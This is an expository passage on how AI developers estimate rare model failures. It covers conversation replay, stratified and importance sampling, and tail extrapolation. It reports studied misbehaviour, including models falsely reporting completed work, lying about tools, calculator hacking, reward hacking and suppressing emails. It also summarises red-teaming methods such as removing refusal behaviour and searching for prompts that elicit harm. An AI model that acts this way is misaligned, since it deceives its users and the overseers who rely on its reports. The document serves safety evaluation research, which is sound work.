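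The simulator may be least accurate when the new model does something unexpected, which is when accuracy matters most. The original session is a good guide to what the tools would return as long as the new model does roughly what the old one did. If the new model deletes a directory that the old one never touched, for example, more of the simulator's output is guesswork.

### Public conversations as a substitute

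Few people outside an AI company can get its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, whose users agreed to publish their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show more of some misbehaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better than one might expect from chats two or three years old, but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

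In a companion study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat also brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, at a rate similar to that in real use. WildChat was much worse at predicting six behaviours that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely reporting that work is complete. Forecast errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for others, although one or two very bad forecasts could produce such a ratio. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

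Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader can hardly detect it without seeing the reasoning.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses long, invented scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests.

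Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement: ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and poor judgement about what to refuse. Newer models also tend to do better on both measures, so release dates alone could account for part of the agreement. Until someone separates these possibilities, a good WildChat ranking is weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

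### The comparison with enumeration still to be made

OpenAI's study didn't compare naturalistic sampling with structural enumeration, so its results don't show that sampling works better. The difficult prompts are a biased sample of real use, taken from conversations in which earlier models did badly. Nobody built them from a list of factors, and they don't cover any stated set of combinations.

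For a fair comparison, a team could list factors such as topic, tone and the tools available, and test a new model on their combinations. It could then label a sample of real conversations with the same factors, weight the test results by how often each combination occurs, and check whether the resulting forecast is more accurate than the one from replay. Williams and colleagues' results don't show which forecast would be more accurate.

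Even then, the comparison would be about rates, which replay is good at measuring. If a replay showed the email assistant suppressing four messages in 200,000, someone would still have to work out which conditions the four had in common.

### Who holds the conversations, and how quickly they age

OpenAI removed names and account details automatically before the analysis, and it publishes only overall rates. This protects users, but outsiders can't repeat the main study. In November 2026, the company began letting some outside researchers work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Such arrangements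 could provide an independent check on the graders and the forecasts without making anyone's conversations public.

A company with no released product has no conversations to replay, and one that sells mainly to businesses may have no right to use its customers' conversations. OpenAI's sample leaves out its business customers. The forecasts may not hold for them, because they may give its models more confidential material and more authority than the average ChatGPT user.

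Like Musa's operational profiles, a replay describes past use. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were fairly similar products released within a few months of each other, so the old conversations remained a reasonable guide. Replay would work less well for testing a major new ability. If the email assistant were newly able to pay bills, the stored mail would contain invoices but no requests to pay them, because users knew that the old version couldn't. Testers would learn little from the new version's replies to that mail about how it handles money. A tester working from a list of factors could add "may make payments" to it before release and write the missing situations by hand.

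## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A replay of 200,000 stored messages would contain about four of the replacement notices that the email assistant suppresses. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has a 9.5% chance of containing it (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000). But a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce such a failure about once every ten days.

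*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, a hundredfold difference in failures. To measure rarer failures with a reasonable number of tests, testers need some idea of where those failures lie.

### Testing one group heavily

In stratified sampling, testers divide inputs into groups, test some groups more heavily than others, and weight the results back to real frequencies. If group *i* makes up a share wᵢ of traffic, and xᵢ of its nᵢ tests fail, the estimated overall failure rate is

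w₁ × x₁/n₁ + w₂ × x₂/n₂ + …

If the draws are independent and group *i* has a true failure rate of θᵢ, the variance of this estimate is

w₁² × θ₁(1 − θ₁)/n₁ + w₂² × θ₂(1 − θ₂)/n₂ + …

Suppose that an assistant fails on 1 in 10 million tasks, and that all the failures happen when the user is away and the assistant can delete mail. If such tasks make up 0.1% of traffic, the failure rate among them is 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of 100,000 of them will include about ten failures. Multiplying the failure rate in that sample by the group's share of traffic gives an overall rate of 0.001 × 10/100,000, or 1 in 10 million.

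The standard deviation of that estimate is about 32% of its value. A simple random sample would need 100 million conversations to be as precise. Ten failures still leave a fairly wide 95% interval, from about 1 in 21 million to 1 in 5.4 million.

Here, a list of factors defines the group, and the group's weight is its share of real conversations. The weight is easy to measure because about 100 of 100,000 logged conversations will belong to the group, and testers can count them without running the new model. Collecting 100,000 real conversations from the group is harder, because it means searching through 100 million. Testers could write the conversations themselves, but the weighting would correct only for how common the group is, not for any differences between their conversations and real ones.

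The example also assumes that no failures occur outside the group. Suppose the testers run another 900,000 conversations from the remaining traffic and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that traffic could still be as high as 1 in 300,000, which is 33 times the overall rate they estimated. The overall rate therefore remains very uncertain, even though they have measured one known problem well.

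The variance is smallest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to wᵢ√(θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)), but testers don't know the failure rates θᵢ beforehand. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the same obstacle to choosing ideal groups. Testers therefore rely on clues about which inputs are likely to fail. One method in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of models that write code, groups inputs by a score of how risky they look. The categories of question that Rahn and colleagues search for could also serve as groups.

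### When the weight is wrong or missing

An error in the weight changes the estimate by the same factor. If the group makes up 1% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the true failure rate is 1 in a million, and the service averages one failure a day instead of one every ten days. More testing of the group wouldn't correct this error. With 10 million draws from the group, the standard deviation would fall to about 3% of the estimate, but the estimate would still be ten times too low.

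Errors this large can easily arise. Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of conversations, but the program that labels the logs also wrongly puts 1% of other conversations in it. The group's share then appears to be about 1.1%, eleven times its real size. If the testers apply that weight to tests of genuine members of the group, their estimate will be eleven times too high.

A group absent from past traffic has a measured weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often its tests fail. Suppose the email assistant gains the ability to pay bills and pays the wrong person in 5% of tests. If users ask for a payment in one conversation in 1,000, the estimate is one wrong payment per 20,000 conversations. But the 1 in 1,000 is a guess until people use the new version. A small trial release could provide a first measurement.

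Grading errors matter too. If the grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, the 100,000 draws will produce about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real failures. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that estimates the grader's error rates separately for each group, since a grader may be more reliable on some kinds of conversation than on others. In this example, though, people could read the roughly 110 flagged replies themselves.

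### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million can arise in different ways. One message in 10 million might cause the failure every time, or every message might cause it once in 10 million replies. In the first case, the main difficulty is finding the message. In the second, any message will do, but the tester may need millions of replies to see the failure. A tester who has found a failure can investigate which case applies by running the same message many more times.

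Importance weighting can reduce the work in both cases. The tester draws from a distribution *q*, in which failures are common, instead of the real distribution *p*. Each failure *x* then counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a failure, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of draws. The accelerated driving simulation weighted its crashes this way. Stratified sampling is a simple version in which every member of a group has the same weight.

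Importance weighting is much easier to apply to rare outputs than to rare inputs from real people. A tester with access to the model can calculate the weights for its outputs exactly, because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. But nobody can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular message.

### Rare replies to the same request

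*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once when 10,000 replies were sampled per request. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

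Some of these may be grading errors. If the grader, a small language model, wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly handled requests would have at least one false alarm. The lower figure for Phi-4 suggests the grader was more accurate than that, at least on Phi-4's replies.

To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by partly removing the difference between its average internal states on harmful and harmless requests, which is associated with refusing. They then sampled from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

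The comparison leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful reply. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, some as low as 5 in a trillion, are therefore largely unchecked.

Rewording a request can turn a rare failure into a common one. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the refusals. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest of the 25 rewordings.

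Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blended Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measured how often several blends complied with each request, then extended the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate followed a roughly straight line when compliance was below 50%. The method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to identify which requests the original would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. This result shows how well the method ranks requests but doesn't test how accurately it estimates their compliance rates.

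A commenter on their post describes how the method could fail. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, while the unsafe version says only "numbskull". Blends of the two will say "numbskull" more and more often, and extrapolating that trend back to the original model will give about one insult in a million replies, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

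*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) deals with a similar problem. The researchers took versions of Qwen3-8B that fine-tuning had made better at writing secure code, and reversed the effect of that fine-tuning until insecure code became common. They then graded one batch of 1,024 outputs. From the token probabilities of each failing output, they calculated how quickly that output becomes less likely as the effect of fine-tuning returns. Averaging over the failures gives the slope of the failure rate on a logarithmic scale, which they used to extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model.

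Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Importance weighting of the same batch also worked well when the failure could take only one form. But on one coding task its estimate was about 77 times too low, because the batch contained none of the insecure programs that the normal model had written. The extrapolation was only 31% too high on that task, but about eight times too low on another.

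### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used a setting where every input has a known probability. They drew each input token independently from a fixed distribution and tested tiny models with one, two or four layers. The model choosing a particular next token stood in for a failure. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use at most 65,536 model runs.

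The two methods based on importance weighting did best. They shifted the inputs towards tokens that made the target more likely, so they worked only if they could find inputs that caused the failure. Another method didn't need to find such inputs. It split the model's final internal state into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs gave a million artificial states. It was less accurate than importance weighting but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

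Wu and Hilton continue to pursue such methods because a search can fail completely. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, similarly argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly.

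A later paper on the same problem, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), breaks a rare event into stages. If there are nine stages, and a tenth of the inputs that reach each stage pass it, one input in a billion passes them all, but the tester never has to measure a probability much smaller than a tenth.

Real messages don't come from a known distribution, so researchers who want realistic inputs have mostly searched for them. For *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, published in June 2025, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in open models, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The agents learn from rewards, but they hardly ever receive one if the behaviour is very rare. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that the team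 therefore used replies from a separate model to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability. The agents can raise this bound gradually, even before the behaviour appears.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by cataloguing over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The searches also exploited weaknesses in the graders. One grader initially counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

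Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many replies to each prompt and found failure rates ranging from 1% to nearly 100%. These rates apply only once someone has sent the prompt, so they don't measure how often the system fails in use.

### Extrapolating to larger numbers of queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how risky the worst queries would be in a set much larger than the one they tested. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour being tested for. This probability is useful even if no sampled reply has shown the behaviour.

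They converted each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). In many datasets, the share *S* of queries with a score above ψ follows a straight line at the high end:

ln *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, the score that one query in *n* should exceed.

A simplified example with two points shows what the line predicts. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold step cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold step cuts it by another third, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 1.7%.

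Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models on them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a normal distribution. Forecasts were more accurate with larger samples. With 900 requests and 90,000 others to forecast for, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

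They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The larger sets of queries repeated ones from a pool of 100,000, so they couldn't contain any kind of request that wasn't already in the pool.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5.

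Angell and colleagues tried a similar forecast with their own estimates of harmful replies. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both sets. The test therefore shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting it for new requests.

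In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested Jones and colleagues' method on real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic". They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, the forecast underestimated the highest risk among the held-out prompts.

They show that this can happen when the sample lacks a rare but risky kind of input. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, so the line is usually fitted only to the milder prompts. A tester who knows about such a group can sample it separately, but extrapolation can't reveal a group that nobody has thought of.

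Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, since it may learn to lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

The scores also need to distinguish bad cases from worse ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a toxicity grader that gave very different texts almost the same score, close to its maximum of 1. A curve fitted to those scores mainly reflects the grader's upper limit.

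### Held-out queries and real deployment

In all of these studies, the researchers compared their estimates with larger samples or held-out data:

| Study | What it estimates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful replies to a given request, and the worst risk among many requests | 10,000 ordinary replies per request; held-out rewordings |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with a given harmful request | 100,000 ordinary replies per request |
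| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code in reply to a given prompt | Direct counts from separate samples |
| Wu and Hilton | Artificial inputs that lead to a chosen token | About 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Jones and colleagues | The worst risk among many queries | Held-out queries written by a model |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The worst risk among many prompts | Held-out user prompts from WildChat |

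None of them compared a forecast with a model's failures after release. Jones and colleagues use "deployment" to mean a larger set of generated queries, and acknowledge that they didn't study how real queries differ from test queries. The WildChat prompts came from real people, but they were talking to older models. OpenAI did compare its replay forecasts with real use, but for behaviours common enough to count in a sample of several hundred thousand conversations.

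If the forecast failure rate is 1 in 10 million, a developer would have to grade about 100 million randomly sampled conversations to find ten failures. After release, the developer could instead draw 100,000 new conversations from the suspected group to check its failure rate, and measure the group's share of traffic again. Failures outside the group would probably still go unnoticed unless users complained.
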